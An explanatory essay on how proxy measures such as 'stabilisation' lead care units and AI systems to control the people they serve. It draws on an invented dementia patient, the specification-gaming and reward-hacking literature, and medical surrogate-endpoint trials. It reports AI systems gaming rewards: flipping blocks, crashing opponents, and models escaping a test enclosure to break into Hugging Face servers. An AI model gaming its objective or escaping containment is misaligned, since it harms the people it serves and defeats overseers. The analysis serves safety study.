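# Optimising "stabilisation" instead of the person: how proxy measures of wellbeing lead systems to control those they serve

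## Stated values, measures and the systems that pursue them

Nursing homes, hospitals and other care services usually have a stated purpose and a number used to judge their performance. So does much of the software that now does part of their work. As people expect, the number often improves when a service fulfils its purpose better, but it can also improve when the service does not. In that case, a service that pursues the number can end up controlling the person in its care. Economists, psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists have described versions of this problem since the 1970s, mostly under different names.

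In an invented case, Ruth is 84, has dementia and calls out at night. The brochure for her care unit says its purpose is "stabilisation". Nobody can count stabilisation, so the unit counts days without incidents, and calling out at night is an incident. The score goes up when staff no longer hear Ruth at night, whatever the reason. A carer may have noticed that her hip hurts when she lies on it, and turned her. But a doctor may instead have prescribed a sedative, someone may have moved her to the far end of the corridor, where her voice does not carry, or she may have stopped calling because she learned that nobody comes.

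"Stabilisation" is the unit's *stated value*, the purpose it is said to serve. The *measure* is the quantity that staff record and managers score, here incident-free days per month. The *true objective* is what the unit's designers, or Ruth, would want if they could state it completely, here Ruth's wellbeing. Wellbeing is hard to observe at three in the morning. If the unit works to raise its count of incident-free days instead of Ruth's wellbeing, the count has become a *proxy*, a measure that a system pursues instead of something that matters more.

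The count is an imperfect measure of stabilisation, which is a familiar problem. Stabilisation is also different from Ruth's wellbeing, because a person can be entirely stable and miserable. A unit that measured stabilisation perfectly would still have this second problem.

A *specification* is the formal or written statement of what a system is to achieve. For the unit it might be a clause in a funding contract, and for a program it is usually a formula. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, distinguishes three levels: the ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer writes down, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. In its office example, management wants employees to understand a topic and orders a yearly training session, which the employees attend but mostly ignore.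 In Ruth's unit, the ideal specification is that she is at ease, the design specification is a count of days, and the revealed specification is what actually happens in her room at night.

That last part depends on who or what is looking for ways to raise the count. An *optimiser* is anything that searches for actions that improve a score, whether it is a trained program or a management team with a monthly target. The search ends in a *policy*, a rule for which action the system takes in each situation. For example, one policy is to sit with Ruth when she calls out after midnight, and another is to close the door. An optimiser guided only by the count will prefer whichever policy leaves fewer incidents in the log.

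### The letter and the purpose

AI researchers usually call this kind of failure "specification gaming". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many machine learning researchers call it "reward hacking", where the reward is the number that a program learns to increase during training.

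In one of the article's examples, now a classic, researchers in 2017 wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, a seemingly reasonable measure of lifting. But flipping a block over is easier than stacking it, so the program flipped the red block. This raised its bottom face well off the floor and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

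The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned, and Krakovna and colleagues put the fault in the description of the task. They compare the flipped block with a now famous move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. Both came from programs finding unexpected ways to score. Krakovna and colleagues place them on one spectrum and concede that no objective test separates the brilliant solutions from the degenerate ones. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the designers wanted. An inspector who has only the unit's log faces the same problem, since a night of good care and a night of heavy sedation leave the same entry.

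### From monetary policy to a cleaning robot

The best-known statement of the problem began as a joke about money. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had estimated how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending, but it broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a 1975 footnote, he wrote that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the much broader version that most people now quote as Goodhart's law,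 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The older version is arguably more useful for Ruth's unit, where quiet nights and comfortable residents may well have gone together for years until someone began to pay for quiet nights.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s. Under what is now called Campbell's law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell gave the example of police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some committed by other people. When employment offices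 rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest clients. Corrupted statistics mislead managers, but the distortion matters more for Ruth because it changes how she is treated.

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called the problem the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, and advised organisations to reward the behaviour they want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to pursue both. A care home, for example, has to let residents move about and also keep them from falling. It might reward the absence of falls and rely on the nurses' training to protect freedom of movement. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but the approach works only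 if something besides the reward leads staff to pursue B.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea a prominent place in the AI safety literature. It uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. If they notice that good cleaning goes with heavy use of bleach and reward bleach consumption, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The second example illustrates Goodhart's law, which the paper cites by name as one of several sources of reward hacking. Another is "wireheading", in which a program interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward. The paper treats this as especially worrying when a human is part of that mechanism, because the program then has an incentive to coerce or harm the human. Ruth is in that position because the unit takes its reading from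 her voice, and the most direct way to change the reading is to do something to her.

### Failures that look similar

Several other problems in Ruth's unit can produce the same misleading number, and they need different fixes.

Suppose the unit detects incidents with a corridor microphone that misses one call in five. The unit's score is too high, but this is only measurement error, because nobody is behaving differently as a result and a new microphone would fix it. The error becomes gaming when a search for higher scores exploits it. For example, a manager might notice that residents near the faulty microphone have fewer recorded incidents and start moving the noisy ones there to raise the score. The robot with closed eyes is a similar case, since its designers could only reward what its cameras picked up.

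A night carer who writes "slept well" after Ruth has shouted until four has tampered with the record. In the sedation case, the log is accurate because Ruth really was quiet. This difference matters greatly in practice because an audit that compares the log with a recording will catch the false entry but not the sedation. Researchers disagree about how to classify tampering. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as part of the specification problem, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that it can count as a case of a program learning the wrong goal. Writing out the specification in full resolves some of the disagreement. A false entry does not satisfy even the letter of a contract that pays for nights without an incident, but it does satisfy one that pays for nights without an incident *in the log*.

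If Ruth gives up calling because nobody comes, one could say that the unit has changed her or that it has disabled its own sensor, and both descriptions fit. Krakovna and colleagues run into the same difficulty with an imaginary traffic program, which might satisfy its users' preferences or might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They find no clear distinction between the two.

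*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program can competently pursue an unintended goal even when its specification is correct. In one experiment, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it but earned no points. During training, each episode lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. When the researchers then ran the agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

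This failure could occur in Ruth's unit even if the designers scored a night-care program on a careful clinical assessment of each resident's comfort, and never on quiet. If every resident in the training data called out when in pain and lay still when well, "keep them comfortable" and "keep them quiet" would earn identical scores, and the program could learn the second. Rewriting the score would not help, because the score was fine, but training on residents who suffer in silence might. One way to tell this failure from specification gaming is to check how the specification scores a night on which Ruth lies sedated and in distress. A high score means the specification is at fault, while a low one means the program learned a goal other than the one specified.

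In practice, that test does not always separate the two faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that they can occur together, when a program is given an imperfect specification and also generalises badly from it. And when designers train a second program to predict human approval and use its predictions as the reward, a failure of generalisation in the second program is a flaw in the specification of the first.

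In the remaining case, the owner of the unit knows that Ruth settles when someone sits with her, knows what another night carer would cost, and chooses the sedative. No proxy misled the owner, whose objective was money and who used the word "stabilisation" only in a brochure. Rudner and Toner point out that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. Better measurement will not fix malice or indifference, though it may make them easier to prove.

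It is hard to say how much of what goes wrong in real institutions is of this last kind, partly because people often learn what a measure is doing only gradually. A manager adopts the score in good faith in January. By June the pharmacy bills have doubled, and the manager has an idea why but keeps the score because the funding depends on it. No definition can identify the month in which the mistake became a choice. The best evidence is probably what people do after somebody has shown them the gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms from AI partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, with a separate heading, structural risks, for harms that arise from incentives and culture with no single agent at fault. Ruth's unit in its ordinary form comes closest to that heading, because the carer, manager and funder can each give a decent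 account of what they did. The paper also warns that its headings overlap and that many concrete cases will be mixtures.

### Organisations and programs

The definitions above apply to both people and code, and involve a score, a search for ways to raise it, and a difference between the score and what matters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses both social media algorithms and residents of Hanoi who were offered a reward for rat tails, and who cut off the tails and let the rats go. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that was given fish for handing in rubbish. It hid the rubbish in a corner and tore off small pieces, exchanging each one for a fish.

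*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) argues by analogy from hospitals that pursue satisfaction scores over diagnostic accuracy, and from institutions that hide their failures, to AI systems trained on human preferences. It proposes that similar dynamics may emerge in these systems. The analogy is a good reason to suspect this but weaker as proof, and testing it requires experiments on the AI systems themselves.

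There are also differences, the first being that staff respond to more than the score. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that accounting research after Kerr reduced the idea of a reward system to incentive pay, and came to treat measuring and paying as enough to produce the behaviour an organisation wants. A night carer in Ruth's unit has had training and has colleagues who will notice things. The law limits what she may do to a resident, and she can hear that Ruth is frightened. Any of these may lead her to sit down by the bed, even if the count gets worse. Exhausted staff seldom devise elaborate schemes for raising a score, but they do reach for whatever is quickest.

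Over time, conscience may protect the real goal less than one would hope. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) simulated agents who competed on a proxy and differed in how much they cared about the real goal. Each agent's way of working was represented as an angle, from 0 degrees (serving only the proxy) to 45 degrees (serving only the goal). The agents began evenly spread, at an average of 22.5 degrees, and then drifted towards the proxy, faster when competition was harder. Competition discouraged the agents who cared most about the goal, and selection removed those whose proxy scores fell behind. The simulation contains no data about carers, but the mechanism is easy to recognise in nursing, where a nurse who lets measured results drop to serve patients gets a poor appraisal.

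A program has no such resistance unless someone builds it in. Developers do train language models to refuse harmful requests, which does part of what conscience does for staff, but they have to specify and measure that behaviour too. The larger difference is that a program can search more thoroughly for ways to raise its score. Rudner and Toner describe a program that won at noughts and crosses by making moves that crashed its opponent's software, and simulated robots that exploited errors in the simulated physics to "surf" on boxes. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their enclosure and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Krakovna and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so the same small flaw in a specification does more harm as algorithms improve. A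 manager who wants more incident-free days will think of the sedative and the closed door, and perhaps of a transfer to another home. A program with access to the medication chart, the lights, the locks and the log could try combinations that no manager would have the patience to test, and it could apply the highest-scoring one overnight in every unit that runs the program.

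## When a measure can stand in for a person's wellbeing

Whether such a combination would harm Ruth depends partly on what it means for her life to go well. Suppose the unit has settled on a sedative. She lies calm all night, apparently untroubled, and the log has recorded no incidents for a month. Philosophers would disagree about how well she is doing, and a number that tracks wellbeing on one theory can fail to track it on another.

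### A sedated Ruth under three theories

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good *for* a person. A quiet corridor may be worth wanting because it is good for the other residents, but Ruth's wellbeing depends on how her own life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists think that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who held the simplest version, valued an experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is. On this view the sedative could be good for Ruth. If her hip hurts for six hours a night and the drug ends the pain, she is better off. But a hedonist would want to know whether the drug has stopped the pain or only the calling, and what else it does. It may leave her groggy until lunch, so that she misses the pleasant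 part of the day, when turning her onto her other side might have stopped the pain without making her groggy. A hedonist does not object to control in itself. If the unit found a drug that made Ruth blissful day and night, and she never learned why, Bentham would have to conclude that her life was going very well.

Many people find it hard to accept hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they were attached to it. He thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, as well as experience doing them. An older objection compares eighty years of a full human life with the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure and can live for any length of time. If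 the value of a life is its total pleasure, as Bentham's arithmetic implies, a long enough oyster life must be better. Some hedonists accept this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism because of a quick thought experiment. Still, anyone who would refuse the oyster's life has a reason to worry about years of mild sedation.

According to desire theorists, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists helped popularise this view, because pleasure is hard to measure and people's choices seem to reveal their preferences. On this view, Ruth's case depends on which of her desires count. If only her present desires matter and she is too drowsy to want anything, she has neither frustrated nor satisfied desires. If desires about her whole life matter most, a long-standing wish never to be drugged for other people's convenience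 would count against the sedative. It would count even while she sleeps, because on the standard version a desire can be satisfied or frustrated without the person feeling anything. But if Ruth had always told her daughter that she would rather take a pill than make a fuss, the same theory would favour the pill. So on a desire theory, control is a loss in itself for people who want not to be controlled, which is probably most people but not everyone.

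Desire theories have trouble with people who have had little chance to want anything other than the life they have. In one well-known example, an orphan raised in a monastery can choose to stay a monk or work outside as a cook or gardener. He stays because he has no idea what life outside is like, although he might have been better off leaving. A resident who has spent four years behind a locked door and no longer asks to go out may be in a similar position, wanting only what the building offers. Some desire theorists reply that the desires that count are those a person would have if fully informed. This reply works better for the monk than for Ruth, because her dementia makes it hard to say what a fully informed Ruth would be like.

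Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. Friendship and knowledge are common entries, and some philosophers add autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, being controlled is a loss in itself for Ruth, even if she is calm and doesn't mind. If the list has only friendship and knowledge, the loss again comes from the sedative's effects, because it makes her doze through her daughter's visits.

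The autonomy entry is hard to apply to Ruth, because her dementia means she can no longer reflect much on informed choices. Deciding when to get up, or whether to leave the lamp on, may be a smaller amount of the same good. This seems plausible, but it needs an argument. Critics also call list theories elitist, because they imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories avoid this by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it, so a choice that Ruth does not care about would add nothing to her wellbeing.

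Someone could accept Bentham's view of Ruth's wellbeing and still think it wrong to sedate her without asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of wellbeing have no direct moral implications, and a person can combine almost any of them with a strict ban on paternalism. For a unit choosing what to measure, though, the theories agree on a good deal. Under all of them, it normally counts against the unit if Ruth lies in pain, wanting help and unable to call for it. The hard case is a resident who is controlled and content, where a more accurate measure of contentment would not settle the disagreement.

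### Compliance, intake and completion

Whichever of these theories is right, a unit cannot observe wellbeing directly, so services count what staff can see. Besides incidents, they often count instructions followed, food eaten and programmes finished.

A compliance rate is the share of instructions a person followed, or of prescribed pills they took. The instructions are usually meant to help, and a resident who takes her heart tablets and uses her walking frame will generally do better than one who refuses both. But the rate measures only obedience, whatever the instruction. If staff tell Ruth to stay in her chair until someone can walk with her, and nobody comes for six hours, she has to sit there the whole time to keep a perfect record. Her legs get weaker, and after a few weeks she stops trying to get up, which makes it even easier for her to comply.

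Staff usually work out intake from what is missing from the plate and the cup. Intake is worth watching because old people who eat too little lose strength quickly, and a poor appetite can be an early sign of illness. Suppose Ruth can feed herself, but takes forty minutes and drops a fair amount on the floor. A carer can spoon-feed her more food in ten minutes. The chart improves, but Ruth loses a part of the day that she enjoyed and still managed herself, and she may soon lose the ability to feed herself. A hedonist would count the lost enjoyment as a harm, and a list theorist who values autonomy would also count her lost autonomy.

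Completion means that a person reached the end of a programme, for example twelve sessions of group exercise. A high completion rate can be a good sign, because people tend to leave programmes that do them no good and many programmes need most of their sessions to work. But Ruth finds the music frighteningly loud from the third session onwards. Leaving would be best for her, but the unit counts a withdrawal as a failure, which lowers its score, so staff wheel her in for the remaining nine sessions.

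### Correlation is not enough

These cases are invented, but clinical trials face the same problem, and there researchers can sometimes check the measure against what happened to the patient. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure that researchers use in place of an outcome patients care about. For example, they might measure tumour shrinkage instead of survival because they can detect shrinkage sooner and with fewer patients.

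A reading can serve as a surrogate for an outcome only if a treatment's effect on the reading predicts its effect on the outcome. For that, the treatment has to affect the patient by changing what the reading measures. This is a much stronger condition than correlation with the outcome, which researchers often assume is enough. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets called that assumption a common misconception, writing that "A correlate does not a surrogate make."

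Fleming and DeMets describe several ways this can fail, all of which could happen to Ruth. Her calling may be a symptom of her distress rather than a cause, in which case silencing her won't relieve it. She may be distressed by both pain and loneliness, and a painkiller that stops the calling treats only the pain. An intervention can also help without changing the measure. A regular afternoon visitor might make her happier while her nights stay the same, and a manager who looked only at the night log would cancel the visits. Finally, a treatment can have effects unrelated to the original problem. A sedative may quieten Ruth but also make her unsteady, so that she falls on the way to breakfast. Fleming and DeMets regard such unintended effects as the most important reason for failure.

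The statistician Ross Prentice gave the requirement a formal version in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he wanted a surrogate for which a test of whether the treatment affects the reading is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate reading and Y for the outcome. Prentice worked with rates of failure over time, but for a single outcome his main criterion comes to this:

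P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the reading (S), learning which treatment the person had must give no further information about the outcome (Y). The reading must also be informative about the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y).

Suppose two residents each called out twice last week, but one was given a sedative every night while the other had a carer at her bedside. We would learn more about how each woman was doing by finding out which one was sedated. Calling out therefore fails Prentice's criterion, which requires that once we know the measure, knowing the treatment gives us no further information about the outcome.

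*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reviews statistical tests for surrogates, calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The criterion also applies to one treatment at a time. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a marker can pass for one intervention and fail for others.

### The surrogate paradox

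Even a treatment that works entirely through the reading can mislead. A treatment may improve the reading on average, and an improved reading may help people on average, while the treatment still makes people worse off on average. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. If ACE stands for an average causal effect, and higher values of S and Y are better, the paradox is:

ACE(Z → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(Z → Y) < 0

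Chen and colleagues invented an example of the surrogate paradox in 2007, with drugs for irregular heartbeat in mind. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) reproduce it in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. The patients in the example fall into two groups that the researchers cannot tell apart.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 70% | 30% |
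| Chance of a steady rhythm, without the drug → with it | 2% → 99% | 98% → 79% |
| Chance of a good outcome, unsteady rhythm → steady rhythm | 98% → 99% | 0% → 98% |
| Effect of the drug on the chance of a good outcome | about +1 point | about −19 points |

In the larger group, the drug steadies almost everyone's heart, but these patients would have been fine anyway. In the smaller group, a good outcome depends on a steady rhythm, and the drug disturbs it in about one patient in five. Averaged over all patients, the drug makes a steady rhythm 62 percentage points more likely, and a steady rhythm makes a good outcome 30 points more likely. A researcher who multiplied the two effects would expect the drug to make a good outcome about 19 points more likely, and would be right if there were no hidden difference between the groups. Instead, the drug makes a good outcome about 5 points less likely.

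Something similar could happen in a care unit. A new night routine might reduce habitual calls from the many residents who were never in trouble, while disturbing the sleep of a few frail residents who badly need it. The number of incident-free days would rise, but the residents would be worse off on average.

Yin and colleagues also show that, in a randomised trial where the treatment works only through the reading, researchers can rule the paradox out if the reading's effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold. They can calculate this threshold from the readings in both arms and the outcomes of people on the old treatment in an earlier study. In the heart example the threshold is about 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule the paradox out. The test concerns averages, but Ruth's daughter would presumably care more about a version for individuals. *A Distributionally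 Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues from 2021 on such a version, which puts limits on the share of people for whom a good reading can hide harm.

### Steadier hearts and more deaths

Three real drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, did worse than the invented one. People who have extra heartbeats from the lower chambers after a heart attack are much more likely to die, and in the 1980s it seemed obvious that suppressing these beats would save lives. The three drugs, then new, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

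The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this at 27 centres between 1987 and 1989. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* summarises the design. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to people who had recently had a heart attack, and adjusted the treatment to see whose extra heartbeats subsided. Only those patients went on to the main trial, so the drugs had already improved the reading in everyone who took part. The trial then randomly assigned them to encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

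NEJM Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and could not explain how the drugs had killed people. A second trial, of moricizine, also ended early because too many patients were dying.

Nobody had faked a reading, and the correlation between extra beats and death was real. Finding the problem required counting deaths and comparing them with those in a comparison group. Checking each patient's heart trace would not have revealed it, because the traces looked better.

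### Patients who took their placebo

The arrhythmia drugs changed a reading without helping the patient. An earlier trial, the Coronary Drug Project, is the best-known case of a different problem. Patients' compliance, which doctors usually call adherence, was associated with survival but didn't cause it.

*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) describes the trial's design. Between 1966 and 1969, the trial enrolled 8,341 men aged 30 to 64 who had survived a heart attack, and randomly assigned them to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. Before the assignment, every man took a placebo for two months, and the investigators kept only those who took at least 80 per cent of it. Clinicians then inspected the men's pill bottles at regular visits and recorded roughly what share they had taken.

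One of the drugs, clofibrate, lowers cholesterol. Among the men assigned to it, 15.0 per cent of those who took at least 80 per cent of their pills died within five years, compared with 24.6 per cent of those who took fewer. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* also gives the figures for the placebo group, where the difference was even larger. In that group, 15.1 per cent of those who took their pills reliably died, compared with 28.2 per cent of those who didn't. Without the placebo figures, anyone would have concluded that clofibrate saved the lives of patients who took it.

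The original investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, but the difference hardly shrank. Many researchers concluded that adherent patients differ from others in some way that nobody can measure. Murray and Hernán disagree. In a 2016 reanalysis, they also adjusted for changes *during* the trial, such as in the men's symptoms and other medication, and the gap between adherers and non-adherers fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. With a better method in 2018, their main estimate was 0.01 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2, so a fairly large gap could remain, but their other models also gave small estimates, between −0.7 and 4.5 points. The most likely explanation is that men whose health was getting worse tended to stop taking their pills.

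Other trials have found the same pattern. In a meta-analysis that the James Lind Library cites, the odds of death for good adherers to placebo were 0.56 times those for poor adherers, almost the same as the 0.55 for people taking real drugs. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo reliably had better outcomes for road and workplace accidents, which a placebo can hardly have prevented. When the drug was harmful, good adherers had 2.9 times the odds of dying, although the confidence interval is wide (1.04 to 8.11).

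This is why Ruth's compliance is useful to a nurse who monitors it without trying to raise it. If Ruth has always taken her tablets and refuses them on Thursday, something may be wrong, and the nurse should find out what. A unit under pressure to raise its compliance rate might crush the tablets into her yoghurt instead. If she refused because she was becoming ill, she would still be ill, and the nurse would have lost the warning.

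### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a similar structure. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a ninth, the control, talked about hobbies or interests. Across the eight groups, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete advice, and whether the model had personal information about the participant. About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later.

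By then, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and related matters into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group relative to where they had started (−0.09, 95 per cent interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up there was no clear difference (−0.02, −0.07 to 0.04).

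Suppose a company scored this chatbot on how often people followed its advice. Conversations about personal problems would score higher than conversations about hobbies, although both left people equally well off after a few weeks. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not (by 0.11 at follow-up), which the company could cite as evidence that its score was valid. But the difference was larger (0.17) in the hobby group, which served as a control, so the correlation is poor evidence that the advice helped. People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

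Compliance and wellbeing both rose slightly when the advice used personal information. The share of people who followed the advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. However, even personalised advice left people no better off than talking about hobbies.

The trial has limits that matter for someone like Ruth. Participants reported their own behaviour, had only one conversation and came from the general population, and a filter removed potentially harmful advice before they saw it. Because every participant had a conversation, the trial shows that advice did no better than a chat about hobbies, but it can't show that advice did no good at all. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. Whether people follow advice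 is therefore some indication of its quality. It seems to be less of an indication of the stakes, since Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the trial to argue that AI companies should offer a mode trained for long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. They suggest tracking delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. These are probably closer to what matters than a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, but they are still surrogates and would need testing as such.

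### Surrogates that work

Medicine would be much slower without surrogates, and some of them work well, with blood pressure the standard example. Fleming and DeMets, who are sceptical of surrogates in general, accept it as reliable for treatment with low-dose diuretics, drugs that make the body shed salt and water. One large programme that began treatment with diuretics reduced total mortality by 17 per cent in people with mildly raised blood pressure, and a later trial in older people confirmed the benefits, with improved survival and fewer heart attacks and strokes.

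The case for using blood pressure as a surrogate rests on more than a correlation. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain that validating a surrogate requires a good understanding of how the disease harms people and of all the treatment's effects, intended or not. Because that understanding is always incomplete, validation also requires a pooled analysis of completed trials to check whether the treatments' effects on the surrogate matched their effects on patients. Researchers have done this for blood pressure drugs, but the result holds for particular drugs or classes of drugs, and a new drug may have another effect that cancels the benefit.

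Whether a lower cholesterol reading on a blood test means fewer deaths depends on the treatment that lowered it. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and older drugs, which lowered cholesterol by 10 per cent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality rose by 1 per cent. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and overall mortality by 30 per cent.

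Calling out at night could become a decent surrogate in the same limited way. Suppose the unit tried only repositioning and pain relief for residents with sore hips, and careful assessments showed that those who called less were also in less pain. Staff could then reasonably rely on the log for that treatment, but they still wouldn't know what a quiet night means after a sedative or a move to the end of the corridor. An optimiser told to raise the count can choose any of these actions, so the count would have to be a valid surrogate for every action the optimiser might take, including ones nobody has thought to test.

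## Why a stability target can reward controlling the person

We can work out which kinds of action a stability score favours, even though we can't test every action in advance. Much depends on why the person's behaviour varies. Some of Ruth's restless nights come from pain, and some of what the unit calls instability is just Ruth deciding to do something.

### Holding a reading steady

An engineer would treat "stabilisation" as a control problem. A thermostat has a *set point*, say 20 degrees, and turns the heating on and off to keep the room close to it. If x is the reading and x* is the set point, a common way to write the aim is:

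minimise E[(x − x*)²]

E stands for the expected value, here the average over many nights. Because of the square, readings above and below the set point count equally, and one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. The expression is also the sum of two parts:

E[(x − x*)²] = (E[x] − x*)² + Var(x)

The first term is the squared gap between the average reading and the set point. The variance, Var(x), measures how much the reading moves around its average. So the unit can improve its result by moving Ruth's average closer to the set point or by making her readings vary less.

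Suppose sensors in Ruth's bed and doorway produce a restlessness reading each night, and her average is already at the set point, so only the variance is left to reduce. Her distress varies from night to night, because sometimes her hip hurts or she wakes up frightened, and this contributes a variance of 4. Her own choices contribute 6, since she may stay up for a concert on the radio, go to bed at eight, or walk to the kitchen at eleven for toast. If distress and choice are independent, the total variance is 10.

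| What the unit does | Left over from distress | Left over from choice | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Cures the distress | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Suppresses the choices | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this target, the unit scores better by stopping Ruth's trips to the kitchen than by treating her hip. The formula treats variation caused by pain the same as variation caused by getting up to make toast, so the unit gains more by removing whichever is larger. If her hip caused more of the variation, treating it would improve the score more. But once her hip was better, all the remaining variation would come from her own choices, and the unit could improve the score further only by restricting her. The healthier a resident is, the more of their variation comes from choice, so the target is most misleading for the healthiest residents.

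The figures in the table are correct only if Ruth's distress and her choices are independent, so that her distress stays at 4 when the unit keeps her in her room. If being shut in frightened her and raised the variance from distress above 6, curing the distress would leave the lower total. And if she walks about at night partly because lying down hurts, treating her hip would also remove some of the variance the unit had attributed to choice. Both effects favour good care, and in a real unit they would sometimes be large enough to matter. But a sedative can still score better, because it can suppress her distress and her choices together and bring the total close to zero.

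### Five routes and their scores

Staff can improve Ruth's reading by at least five *routes*. They can help her by finding out what hurts. They can restrict her with a drug or a locked door. They can persuade her, perhaps by telling her every evening that considerate people don't call out. They can exclude her by moving her to another home, or exclude people like her by turning them away at admission. Or they can re-record the shouting by leaving it out of the log or entering it under a heading that doesn't count as an incident.

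The last four are not always wrong. A frightened resident may be glad to be persuaded that the noise in the pipes is not a burglar, and some people would be better off elsewhere because they need more nursing than a small unit can give. But all five can produce the same improvement in the log, and only helping is sure to address the problem with Ruth's hip.

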